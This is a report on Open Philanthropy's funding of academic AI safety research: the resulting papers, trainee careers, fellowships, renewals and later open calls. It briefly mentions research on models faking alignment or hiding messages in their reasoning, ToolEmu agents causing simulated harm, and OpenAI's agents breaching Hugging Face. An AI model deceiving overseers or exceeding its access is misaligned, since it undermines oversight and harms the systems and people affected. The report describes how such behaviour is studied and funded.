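In *Hallucinative Topological Memory for Zero-Shot Visual Planning*, Liu, Kurutach and colleagues (2020) tried to make planning work in surroundings the system had never explored. Given a picture of the new obstacles, a generative model produces many images of the block in possible positions. Another network scores how easily each image could follow each of the others. The method weights each connection by the inverse of its score, then uses a standard algorithm to find the route from start to goal with the lowest total weight.

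Five people rated five plans from each method on a scale from 0 to 1. They judged whether a single action could produce each change and whether the last picture was within one action of the goal. The researchers separately ran each method on 20 tasks. The video-prediction method in the table had extra help because the researchers told it which pixels belonged to the block.

| Method | Obstacle | Steps look possible | Plan reaches goal | Block reached goal |
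|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | Simple | 0.88 | 1.00 | 95% |
| New method | Complex | 0.96 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Earlier image-graph method | Simple | 0.00 | 1.00 | 55% |
| Earlier image-graph method | Complex | 0.00 | 1.00 | 30% |
| Video prediction | Simple | 0.84 | 0.04 | 90% |
| Video prediction | Complex | 0.56 | 0.00 | 35% |

With both obstacles, the new method moved the block to the goal most often, and its planned steps looked the most feasible. The earlier graph method matched or slightly beat it only on whether the plan itself reached the goal. In a harder test, where a block had to turn to fit through an opening, the new method succeeded 7 times out of 10 and video prediction once.

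The older methods' scores point to a problem with inspecting plans. In the earlier graph method's plans, the block jumped through walls or split in two, yet the real block still reached the goal in more than half of the simple tasks. Video prediction succeeded in 90% of them, though its plans almost never showed the block reaching the goal. The systems replanned as they went, so the plan a person rated was often not the one the system finished with. An operator would have to approve every new plan, which is slow, or accept that the approved pictures may soon be out of date.

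The 2019 and 2020 papers probably resulted from the grant, because they match its subject, dates and recipients. Neither tested whether an operator who could veto plans would prevent accidents. Pictures also leave out anything the camera cannot see. If the delivery robot from Levine and Dragan's proposal carried its water in a closed metal container, a plan to deliver the container empty would look the same as a plan to deliver it full.

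### Steinhardt's grant and changed images

Open Philanthropy named three topics for Steinhardt's award: robustness, value learning (getting a system to learn what people care about) and aggregating preferences (deciding what the system should do when people want different things).

Much of the group's best-known work in 2020 and 2021 came from Dan Hendrycks, a doctoral student whom Steinhardt supervised with Dawn Song, another Berkeley professor. Hendrycks received an Open Philanthropy fellowship in 2020, so acknowledgments of Open Philanthropy in his papers may refer to the fellowship rather than Steinhardt's grant.

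Liang's group had mostly studied tiny changes made by an attacker, while Hendrycks, Steinhardt and others studied larger changes that arise without one. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, posted five months before the grant, they collected 7,500 unaltered photographs that a standard classifier got wrong. A different classifier was right on only about 2% of them, so the two classifiers shared weaknesses.

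*The Many Faces of Robustness* appeared in June 2020, during the grant period. Its main dataset, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures, toys and other depictions of 200 kinds of object. A standard network misclassified about 8% of ordinary photographs of those objects and 64% of the depictions. The researchers then trained it on images they had distorted by passing them through other networks with randomly altered settings. This training, combined with an earlier method of mixing distorted images, lowered the error on the depictions to 53%.

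The same techniques did little for photographs of shopfronts from a different country. No method the researchers tried helped with every kind of change, so a developer could not use a good robustness score on one kind to predict how well a model would perform on another kind.

### ETHICS

In August 2020, Hendrycks, Steinhardt and others released ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 short examples, in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It tests whether a language model can predict ordinary moral judgements. Its five parts cover justice, duties, virtues and vices, wellbeing, and everyday moral intuitions. For example, a model may have to decide whether an excuse is reasonable, or which character trait a person's behaviour shows.

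The part on wellbeing is the closest to a reward function. Each example describes two situations, one more pleasant than the other. The model learns a number U for each situation s, and the probability it gives to the first being more pleasant is

P(s₁ better than s₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(s₁) − U(s₂))))

The probability is one half if the two numbers are equal, and about 88% if U(s₁) is higher by 2. Developers train reward models for language models on people's comparisons in much the same way.

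The paper's best model, which the researchers had trained on the dataset, averaged about 71% across the five parts and about 48% on a harder set of examples chosen to defeat simple shortcuts. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, scored about 39% on the ordinary test after seeing only a few examples. Random guessing would score about 24%. On three of the five parts, a model got credit only if it answered a whole group of related examples correctly, so it could not score well by reacting to single words.

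ETHICS deliberately leaves out dilemmas on which people disagree. This made the answers easier to defend but avoided the problem of aggregating preferences, which none of the papers described here addresses. A high score shows only that a model can predict what people would say. The model could still take an action that it predicts people would condemn.

The group began to address this gap in October 2021 with *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, which labelled the moral significance of actions in 25 text adventure games. The researchers used a model trained on ETHICS to discourage a game-playing agent from harmful actions. The agent behaved less harmfully and still did about as well at the games. This was a small test of whether what a model has learned about human values can guide its behaviour, and the games were far simpler than the real world.

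### A test of 57 subjects

In September 2020, the group published *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, which introduced a test of general knowledge usually called MMLU. The test has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, law, computer science and virology. The group took many of the questions from practice material for examinations. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing gets about 25% of them right.

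Earlier language tests mostly measured skills such as grammar or everyday reasoning, and models had often matched people on them within a year or two. MMLU instead tested what a model had learned from its general training text. It didn't need its own large training set, because a model could answer after seeing five sample questions or none.

The largest version of GPT-3 got 43.9% right, and its smaller versions were close to chance. UnifiedQA, a model trained specifically to answer questions, got 48.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts, each answering in their own field, would get about 90%. GPT-3 got 69% on American foreign policy but only 26% on college chemistry, and it was near chance on a set of moral scenarios taken from ETHICS. In some subjects its average confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, the kind of calibration error that Liang's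 group was studying.

Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, and the best models of 2024 reached about 90%. Researchers who rechecked a sample of MMLU questions in 2024 estimated that about 6.5% had errors, such as a wrong answer key, so a difference of a point or two between leading models meant little. Another team released MMLU-Pro, which had harder questions and ten possible answers to each. In 2025, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released *Humanity's Last Exam*, with questions that models at the time mostly got wrong. By 2026, MMLU no longer distinguished the strongest models from each other.

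### Did safety money speed up AI?

For several years, companies announcing a new language model almost always quoted its MMLU score. Critics can therefore object that a project linked to safety funding gave developers a common target and helped them compete to build more capable systems. If advanced AI is dangerous and safety research needs time, anything that speeds up AI development does some harm by leaving less time for that research.

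*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Abbeel's lab, raises the same concern more directly. It adapts the kind of network used in language models to reinforcement learning, and its acknowledgements include Open Philanthropy without naming a grant. The money could have come from Abbeel and Tamar's award or from Russell's centre.

Their network trains on recordings of earlier attempts at a task. At each step t, a recording gives the situation, the action and the total reward still to come:

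R_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

The network learns to predict the action from the rest. In a recorded game where the player went on to earn 90 points, every action before those points is an example of what to do when R is 90. An operator can then enter a high value for R, and the network produces actions likely to accompany that reward. Chen and colleagues presented this as a simple method that could benefit from progress in language modelling. It was meant to improve agents' performance at their tasks rather than their safety.

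Defenders of MMLU can reply that preparing for advanced AI requires measuring how fast it is arriving, and they have some good evidence. In 2021, Steinhardt's group paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores in June 2022 on MMLU and on MATH, the group's new set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected about 57% on MMLU and 13% on MATH. The actual scores were about 68% and 50%. The tests made precise forecasts possible, and the results were an early public sign that experienced forecasters were badly underestimating progress.

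They can also argue that developers would have moved just as fast without these papers. OpenAI had released GPT-3 before MMLU existed, and could already measure progress more simply by how well a model predicts the next word. Companies also had strong commercial reasons to improve their models. A similar argument applies to *Decision Transformer*, since Levine's lab at Berkeley posted a very similar method a day later.

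This second argument also weakens the case for the grants, because if someone else would soon have built a broad test of knowledge, MMLU's benefit to safety was small too. The forecasts are a better defence, because they used the test in a way that a developer had little reason to pay for. The only comparable defence of *Decision Transformer* is that a funder who lets researchers choose their own projects must expect some of them to work on capabilities.

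Hendrycks later proposed a stricter standard. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), he and Mantas Mazeika argued that safety researchers should improve safety relative to general capabilities, and avoid work that mainly makes systems more capable. MMLU measures general capability almost by design. *Safetywashing* (2024), which Hendrycks also co-wrote, found that scores on many supposed safety tests, including ETHICS, closely track general capability. A developer could therefore report progress on ETHICS just by training a larger model.

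Steinhardt's grant was worth $370,333 a year and supported many projects besides MMLU. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI gives much more reason to worry that safety money might speed up AI.

### The smaller grants

The $55,000 grant for Jared Kaplan and Brice Ménard at Johns Hopkins funded research that could be useful for both safety and capabilities. In January 2020, two months before the award, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had shown that a language model's error falls in a regular way as developers add data, computing power and parameters, which are the model's adjustable numbers. Outsiders can use this pattern to forecast progress, and developers can use it to estimate how much they would gain from a larger model.

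In April 2020, Kaplan and Utkarsh Sharma, also at Johns Hopkins, proposed an explanation. If the data really varies in only d independent ways, and a model has N parameters, they predicted that its loss would fall roughly as

L ∝ N^(−4/d)

When d is 8, a model needs 4 times as many parameters to halve its loss. When d is 40, it needs about 1,000 times as many. The evidence for this prediction was clearest in small artificial tasks, where the researchers could control d. The paper fits the grant's subject, and one of the grant's recipients is an author, but it appeared only a month after the award, so the researchers had probably done most of the work before the award.

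Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr received $100,000 in 2018 for machine learning security. Their 2019 paper *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* probably came out of this grant. A model trained to resist tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few pixels or rotates the image. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in a simple statistical setting, a model cannot be fully robust to several kinds of attack at once. In 2020 Tramèr and three other researchers broke 13 published defences whose inventors had tried to test them against tailored attacks. Liang's group had turned to certificates because of failures like these.

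Dorsa Sadigh's seminar grant at Stanford covered only speakers' travel, so it produced no research of its own. Stanford moved its classes online because of the pandemic two months after the award, and the grant may have paid for few visits before then.

Chris Maddison, a professor at Toronto, received $520,000 over four years in December 2020, a return to the length of the older grants. Roger Grosse, another Toronto professor, received a grant in a later round, which Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* dates to April 2022.

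Maddison's award probably led to ToolEmu, which he, his student Yangjun Ruan and others released in 2023. Testing an AI agent on a real bank account or email system is slow and risky, so ToolEmu uses one language model to simulate the tools and another to judge whether the agent has caused harm. The researchers tested agents in 144 situations involving 36 tools. Even the safest agent failed in about 24% of the situations, according to the automatic judge. Human reviewers thought about 69% of the failures ToolEmu found could have happened with real tools, so the method was better suited to finding possible dangers than to measuring exactly how common they were.

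## What became of the students and young researchers

Dewey expected most of the value of the technical grants to come from the people they trained. The table shows what became of eleven young researchers who wrote papers on the funded topics, including at least one from each of the six largest grants. Research on reliability counts as safety research here, as it did for Open Philanthropy.

| Researcher | Lab | Latest known position | Outcome |
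|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | Liang | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon | University or non-profit |
| Pang Wei Koh | Liang | Assistant professor, University of Washington | University or non-profit |
| Robin Jia | Liang | Assistant professor, University of Southern California | University or non-profit |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Russell | Associate professor, MIT | University or non-profit |
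| Adam Gleave | Russell | Chief executive, FAR.AI | University or non-profit |
| David Krueger | Bengio | Professor at Cambridge by 2022, later at Montreal | University or non-profit |
| Dan Hendrycks | Steinhardt | Director, Center for AI Safety | University or non-profit |
| Rohin Shah | Russell | Head of AGI alignment and safety, Google DeepMind | Safety at an AI company |
| Collin Burns | Steinhardt | Alignment researcher, OpenAI (2023) | Safety at an AI company |
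| Thanard Kurutach | Abbeel | Research engineer, Cruise (2021) | Other work |
| Siddharth Reddy | Levine and Dragan | Not established | Not counted |

Of the ten other than Reddy, seven went into safety research at a university or non-profit, two joined safety teams at AI companies and one took other work. Raghunathan was still at Carnegie Mellon in April 2026, when she gave a talk at Princeton University, and Jia's ALLeGRo Lab was posting news in February 2026. Kurutach's job at Cruise dates from 2021, and he has probably moved since, because General Motors stopped funding the company's robotaxis in late 2024.

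The count also depends on how broadly one defines safety. Hadfield-Menell works on making AI systems act in line with the goals of their users and of society. Gleave's recent research is about detecting hidden or deceptive behaviour in leading models, according to FAR.AI's profile *Adam Gleave*. Jia wants to understand language systems and make them reliable, and Koh, according to Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that supports him, works on reliable machine learning. Many researchers study reliability with no thought of catastrophe. If only work aimed at preventing serious harm from AI counted, Koh and Jia would probably move to "other work", and the split would be five, two and three.

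Five of the eleven became professors and can train their own students. By 2022 Krueger was supervising two doctoral students at Cambridge, Lauro Langosco and Usman Anwar, who both worked on alignment and won Open Philanthropy fellowships that year.

### The people a list of names leaves out

This list favours people who wrote well-known papers and became professors, because they are easy to find. A student who lost interest in safety after two years may leave no trace. The unknown cases, such as Reddy's, probably include more "other work" than the known ones do, because people who leave research are harder to follow.

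The announcements of departures from Russell's centre, usually called CHAI, give a slightly less selective list. CHAI (2020) reported that Shah was going to DeepMind, Hadfield-Menell to MIT and Jaime Fernández Fisac to Princeton. CHAI (2021) listed four more departures. Karthika Mohan, a postdoc, became an assistant professor at Oregon State University, and Kurutach went to Cruise. Two research engineers left, Cody Wild for Google Research and Steven Wang for a master's degree in Zurich.

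Three of these seven people clearly continued working on safety: Shah, Hadfield-Menell and Fisac, who works on safe robots. The other four may have too, but their new jobs don't show it. Three out of seven is well below nine out of ten, and even this list favours successes, because a centre has little reason to announce that a student has dropped out.

### The professors' own moves

Several of the professors also took on work outside their universities. Dragan went to Google DeepMind. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, a guide to safety teams, lists her there alongside Shah, whose doctorate she had helped supervise. In 2024, Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems.

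Others went to companies whose main business is making AI more capable. Pineau and Precup began leading new Montreal labs for Facebook and DeepMind, respectively, in autumn 2017, within months of receiving their $800,000 grant. Levine co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence in 2024, and Abbeel joined Amazon the same year. Kaplan, who had shared the small Johns Hopkins grant, co-founded Anthropic in 2021.

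Dragan's move fits Open Philanthropy's hope that researchers would bring an interest in safety to industry. But a second job at a company takes some of the professor's attention, which is part of what a grant pays for.

### A fellowship paid directly to students

Until 2018 Open Philanthropy supported students mainly through their professors. Dewey said in 2017 that he was "quite bullish" about offering doctoral fellowships as well. He expected much of the best research to come from students who started thinking about the problems early and were free to try many approaches. A fellowship could also reach students whose professors had no interest in safety.

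Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* dates the first class to May 2018. The class had seven fellows, chosen from more than 180 applicants. Open Philanthropy put the cost at about $1,245,000 over five years, up from the $1,135,000 in Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. It chose fellows for their academic record, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and interest in making AI's long-term effects a central focus of their research. Fellows could choose what to work on, and Open Philanthropy planned to bring them together once or twice a year.

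Its suggestions for applicants covered Dewey's two priorities (reward learning and reliability) and interpretability, which means making a model's internal workings understandable to people. Open Philanthropy named Russell's centre and Steinhardt's lab among the groups already working on alignment, so it was directing applicants towards professors it funded.

The last column of the next table counts fellows advised by a grant-holding professor. The count includes Dami Choi, whose co-supervisor Maddison received his own grant in December 2020.

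| Class | Fellows listed | Applicants | Estimated cost | Advised by a grant-holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | 180+ | $1,245,000 | 1 |
| 2019 | 8 | 175+ | $2,325,000 | 1 |
| 2020 | 10 | 380+ | $2,300,000 | 3 |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | $1,000,000 | 1 |
| 2022 | 11 | – | $1,840,000 | 3 |
| **Total** | **41** | | **$8,710,000** | **9** |

For 2021, Good Ventures recorded five fellows and $1.3 million. Open Philanthropy gave a lower cost and referred to four fellows, though it listed five. Perhaps one fellow declined the money or left early.

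The fellowship soon became larger than the programme of grants to professors. From 2018 to 2020, Open Philanthropy committed about $5.9 million to fellows and about $3.1 million in new awards to professors. The fellowship also cost less per student, averaging a little over $210,000, compared with about $446,000 per planned student for Liang's grant. This comparison overstates the difference, because Liang's grant covered more than student support and some fellows were already partway through their doctorates.

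The overlap between the two programmes went beyond those nine fellows. Five others were about to start at Berkeley or Stanford when they won the fellowship, and their announcements named no adviser. One of them, Burns, went on to work with Steinhardt. Several more fellows had earlier connections with funded groups. Among the 2020 fellows, Ethan Perez had worked at Bengio's institute, and Pineau had co-supervised Peter Henderson's master's thesis at McGill. Cynthia Chen, a 2022 fellow, had interned at Russell's centre. Adding the successes of the grants to those of the fellowship would therefore count some people twice.

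### Fellows outside AI safety

Many fellows were not safety researchers when they applied. When people in an online discussion treated them as safety researchers, Catherine Olsson, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI grants, replied that most weren't. One participant concluded that the justification for funding them must then be quite different. The justification could still be field-building, if the fellowship persuaded strong researchers to take up safety after joining.

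The fellows went on to different kinds of work. Perez became a safety researcher at Anthropic. Noam Brown, a 2018 fellow who had built a program that beat top poker players, later worked on reasoning models at OpenAI. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, a company that develops language models, in 2019, the year he became a fellow. This was in line with his research, which Open Philanthropy had described as a search for ways to scale neural networks "towards trillions of parameters".

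Critics who think that safety money speeds up AI can fairly point to Gomez and Brown, but both were already very successful and would probably have done similar work without a fellowship. When Perez won his fellowship, he was already studying how models could learn to answer questions that people cannot, so he too would probably have done similar work without it.

### How the fellowship ended

In October 2021, Asya Bergal of Open Philanthropy invited applications for what became the last class. The fellowship offered a $40,000 annual stipend plus tuition and fees for up to five years, with the possibility of renewal (Bergal 2021, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*). Students who already had funding could apply if the fellowship's mission and community appealed to them. Those students could have pursued a doctorate without the money, so any effect on them had to come from the freedom and community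 the fellowship offered.

Open Philanthropy awarded the 2022 fellowships that April and split the cost of five equally with the Future of Life Institute. It lists no later class and does not appear to have said publicly why it stopped. It says it has continued to support individuals in other ways, including through a programme for people at any stage who want to move into work on global catastrophic risks.

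The Future of Life Institute continued its own doctoral fellowship, which it had started in 2021, but that programme has now paused too. According to its *Fellowships*, the institute is not accepting applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme's direction.

### Interest that came before the money

Shah's career is probably the best case for Russell's centre. He began his doctorate in 2014 in program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs. According to CHAI's short biography, *Rohin Shah*, he joined the centre in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. 80,000 Hours later introduced him as head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. When he wanted to change subject, the centre had been open for about a year and had professors ready to supervise him, though it was not the source of his interest in safety. Without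 the centre, he might have taken longer to switch, or left the university to do so.

Several others had already shown what they could do when Open Philanthropy chose them, so the funder can take less credit for their work. Hadfield-Menell had already written the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning when the centre opened. Gleave won his fellowship in the fifth year of his doctorate, more than two years after *Adversarial Policies*. Raghunathan had posted her first paper on certified defences four months before she became a fellow. Open Philanthropy may still have helped them stay in the field. According to a profile from ICLR, a machine learning conference, it later supported Raghunathan's own group at Carnegie Mellon.

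### What a comparison would take

The number of researchers a training programme added depends on how many of its participants would have gone into safety anyway. Nobody can observe that directly, but a funder can look at similar people who did not get the money. The fellowship's first four classes drew more than 1,100 applications for 30 places, so many good candidates must have narrowly missed, and they form a natural comparison group.

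Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the 41 fellows were working on safety ten years later, as were 45% of 41 finalists who had just missed out. If we simply counted the fellows working on safety, we would credit the fellowship with about 25 safety researchers. If we compared the two groups, we would credit it with only the 15-percentage-point difference, or about six researchers.

Even that result would be uncertain with groups this small. The standard error of the difference, roughly how far chance alone would typically move it, is

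√(0.6 × 0.4/41 + 0.45 × 0.55/41) ≈ 0.11

or 11 points, so a gap of 15 could easily be luck. Each group would need nearly 90 people before the gap reached two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. The comparison would also tend to flatter the fellowship, because the selectors were looking for an interest in AI's long-term effects and the winners probably had more of it to begin with. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a study like this.

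The grants to professors are even harder to judge, because Open Philanthropy approached them individually and there was no pool of rejected applicants. Comparing Liang's students with students in a similar lab that had no safety grant would not isolate the grant's effect, because students choose their supervisors partly by subject and the two groups would have differed from the start. AI companies also hired many more safety researchers after 2022, so some students who finished around then would have found such work whoever had funded their doctorates.

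## Renewals, open calls and judgements since 2021

No published study compares the funded students with similar unfunded ones, but Open Philanthropy had to decide whether to keep funding these labs. Its staff knew the labs better than most outsiders did, and for some grants had said in advance what would justify more money.

### Later awards to the same people

The table compares the yearly value of each first grant with a later award to the same professor or institute.

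| Recipient | First grant, per year | Later award | Date | Years | Later award, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's centre | $1,111,110 | $11,955,246 | Jan 2021 | 5 | $2,391,049 |
| Liang | $334,400 | $1,500,000 | Nov 2021 | 3 | $500,000 |
| Montreal | $600,000 | $2,000,000 | 2024 | 2 | $1,000,000 |
| Dragan | $362,504 (with Levine) | $775,000 | Feb 2025 | – | – |
| Steinhardt | $370,333 | $2,587,634 | May 2025 | 3 | $862,545 |

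These later awards total $18.8 million, more than all the professors' awards from 2016 to 2020 combined. Russell's centre received nearly two-thirds of that money. The full total is higher because the table omits Steinhardt's support from March 2022 and a grant that helped Dragan's lab through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

Russell's centre had reached the $2 million yearly budget that Open Philanthropy hoped for in 2016, though later than forecast, and the renewal alone was worth more than that each year. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy expected the larger grant to expand the centre's research and student training, but the short description of the renewal does not assess what the first grant had achieved. Open Philanthropy revised the amount in April 2024, so it may have approved a different sum in 2021.

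Open Philanthropy had planned to decide whether to renew Liang's grant based partly on his success in bringing students into the field. When it renewed the grant, it said it hoped to speed up technical progress and build a pipeline of younger researchers, which were two of its three goals from 2017. It did not say how far the first grant had met those two goals. Later awards to Liang included smaller grants and money for benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems.

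Steinhardt's 2025 award pays only for computing resources, which his students and other Berkeley researchers will share, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. Dragan's award came more than three years after her joint grant with Levine was due to end. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* mentions neither Levine nor the earlier project.

Montreal's grant had the clearest test for renewal. Bengio would probably lose his funding if half or more of the money went to directions that Open Philanthropy did not find promising, and no renewal followed in 2020. The 2024 award does not look like a belated decision that the 2017 grant had met this test. Open Philanthropy described the award in one sentence, as support for the institute's research on AI safety. It did not call the award a follow-up to the 2017 grant, although it described the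 renewals for Russell's centre and Liang that way. Bengio had also become a prominent voice on AI risk by then, so Open Philanthropy was judging a different case from the one it had funded in 2017.

### How much a renewal proves

A renewal shows that the funder expected the next few years of work to be worth funding. The first grant may have gone well, but the funder may also have had more money to spend, thought the subject had become more urgent, or wanted to avoid leaving students without funding halfway through a doctorate.

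Imagine a funder whose grants succeed half the time, and which renews 90% of the successes and 60% of the failures. The share of renewed grants that had succeeded is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

On these invented numbers, news of a renewal should raise an outsider's estimate that a grant succeeded only from 50% to 60%. A refusal should lower it to 20%, because this funder rarely refuses to renew a successful grant. The lack of a Montreal renewal would therefore change the estimate more than Liang's renewal would, if outsiders knew that Bengio had asked for one.

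Turnover at Open Philanthropy makes the renewals even harder to interpret. Ajeya Cotra, who took charge of technical grants in 2023, described the programme's history in a job announcement, *New roles on my team* (Cotra, 2023). Dewey led it at first, Catherine Olsson joined by about 2019, and Nick Beckstead later managed both. All three left in 2021. Karnofsky then handled the bigger grants himself and Asya Bergal the smaller ones, with nobody in overall charge. Steinhardt's 2022 support and probably Liang's renewal date from this period, so the people who approved them may not have set the original terms.

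### Grants for a single subject

In 2021, before they left, Olsson, Dewey and Beckstead also investigated grants to several researchers working on adversarial robustness, which is how well a model withstands adversarial examples.

| Researcher | University | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | $1,430,000 |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 |
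| David Wagner | Berkeley | $330,000 |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 |
| Cihang Xie | Santa Cruz | $265,000 |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Berkeley (postdoc) | $87,829 |
| **Total** | | **$3,823,621** |

Every award except Raghunathan's ran for three years. Open Philanthropy put more than a third of the money into Madry's research, while the grants to Schmidt, Tsipras, Jia and Xie were for early-career work. Two of the eight recipients came from Liang's lab. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* dates Jia's award to August 2021, when Raghunathan also received hers. Both were starting careers in which they would supervise their own students, the outcome Dewey had wanted from the first grants.

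Kolter is a more awkward case because he and Eric Wong had developed certified defences at about the same time as Liang's group. Open Philanthropy was therefore funding someone who had already shown that he would do such work without its support. The grant may still have let him do more of it.

At least two of the eight received more money. Open Philanthropy gave Raghunathan $343,235 over three years once she had her own group at Carnegie Mellon. It gave Xie a further $114,000, which it said would pay for two graduate students.

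### The 2022 call

The next step was to let researchers apply. Beckstead had started a call for projects on AI alignment that used deep learning systems, and Bergal took it over. Good Ventures puts the total at $16,604,737 and names 24 recipients, for an average of about $690,000 if the list is complete. They proposed work in four main directions:

- interpretability
- measuring and forecasting risks
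- improving the human feedback that developers use to train models
- making AI systems truthful and honest

The call spread money far more widely than the first grants had. The 24 recipients worked at 21 institutions, and only one was at Berkeley, which had received most of the earlier money. A few had links to the first grants. Michael Wellman had been a collaborator at Russell's centre, Hadfield-Menell had been a student there, Krueger had studied in Montreal, and Tatsunori Hashimoto had worked with Liang's group on distribution shift. Nothing in this report connects most of the others with the earlier programme.

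In 2017 Open Philanthropy approached professors one at a time and held long conversations about what would be useful. Five years later it could publish a list of topics and find two dozen research groups worth funding. This is some of the better evidence that the field had grown, but language models had also improved greatly, and a professor who studied them could now propose work on honesty or human feedback without leaving their own subject.

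### Nobody to read the proposals

Cotra began making grants in October 2022. The next month, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with a charitable fund that had promised money to many researchers. She spent her first few months on emergency applications from people who had lost this funding, most of them academics who ran labs.

By October 2023 Cotra was still the only person working mainly on technical safety grants, apart from an assistant who had joined the week before. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity and AI governance teams each had five people. Cotra said she had been too busy to invite applications, meet academics who might take up safety research, or review what large grants had produced. She had closed most of the old programmes and was starting almost from scratch.

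Spending rose despite the shortage of staff. Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022, and she had recommended a similar amount by October 2023. Both figures were considerably larger than the annual totals for the previous several years, when the team was bigger. The shortage probably did affect who got the money, because a grantmaker with no spare time can approve one large grant to an organisation she already knows much faster than she can assess ten professors she has never met.

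Staff time was only part of the explanation. In late 2022 Steinhardt had sent Cotra a list of academics he thought Open Philanthropy should approach. He later complained in an online discussion that it had failed to fund some obvious candidates, which he blamed on a bias against academia. Cotra replied that she had not rejected anyone on the list, that she should have contacted some of them sooner, and that she expected to agree with many of his assessments. But she also said they disagreed about how good academic culture is at finding the truth and how much academic research had contributed to alignment so far, and that this had probably led her to give the list lower priority. Steinhardt was defending his own profession and was himself a grantee, but Cotra's answer partly supports him.

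Peter Favaloro, who took over the technical programme in late 2024, agreed that a shortage of technical grantmakers had held back spending. But he added that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they had missed, they found surprisingly few excellent proposals ready to fund. The two explanations are compatible, because professors rarely write a detailed proposal for a funder that isn't taking applications.

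### The 2025 call

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* invited applications for AI safety research grants in early 2025. Open Philanthropy offered roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if the proposals were good, and described the request as partly an experiment to gauge demand. Applicants started with a 300-word summary and could expect a reply within two weeks. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could fund a new professor's first years.

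The call listed 21 research areas, most of them about language models. They included tests of whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals, hidden messages in a model's written reasoning, and ways to estimate the chance of behaviour too rare to find by random testing. Much of the earlier robustness research had tried to improve adversarial training. Open Philanthropy now described it as a method that had failed to make AI agents reliably avoid harmful goals, and wanted alternatives.

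Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that total giving for technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, and credits the call with contributing to the increase. The staff had also changed how they approved grants to work faster. Recipients included Huan Sun, an associate professor of computer science, who won two grants, according to Granted AI's *AI safety research attracts funding from Open Philanthropy* (2025). Good Ventures also lists $1.1 million for Redwood Research, a non-profit, to work with outside researchers on projects related to the call.

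Open Philanthropy has also paid others to choose which academics to fund. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, used a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy to support academics and independent researchers. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, it too lacked people to evaluate applications, so it considered only researchers whom trusted experts had nominated. One grant went to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, to study how to explain the decisions of programs that play chess or Go better than any person. A researcher without the right contacts would have had little chance, as was also true of the first grants in 2016 and 2017.

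### Professors among many grantees in 2026

Universities are now a smaller part of a much larger programme. In September 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $28,675,000 over three years for FAR.AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. This was about twice what all the professors received from 2016 to 2020. Redwood had a $36 million grant by September 2026. That month, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that OpenAI had brought Redwood in to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

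The funder, by then called Coefficient Giving, was also trying to create new organisations. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in March 2026 that helping to found a new grantee takes much more work per dollar at first, but that the organisation may later be able to use far more money. He warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year as a result. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives. The funder has not ended open calls, and trainees on its technical team help draft sections of a future one, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

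Professors can also seek funding from other sources. The British government's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with money from governments, charities and companies. The institute has since announced the project's first 60 awards and a total of £27 million for alignment research, £5.6 million of it from OpenAI.

Berger expected new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen to safety funding if the value of the leading AI companies fell by about 80%, and suspected that Moskovitz's wealth depended heavily on AI. Professors who promise students five years of support depend on that funding continuing.

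### What the staff have said about the results

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a summary of its 2017 internal review, which covered impact, lessons and expectations for a broad set of AI grants. A summary would have come too early to judge the professors, since most of their grants were less than a year old. When Karnofsky reported that the review was complete, he named early signs of impact in criminal justice and farm animal welfare, but none in AI. He planned more such reviews for 2018.

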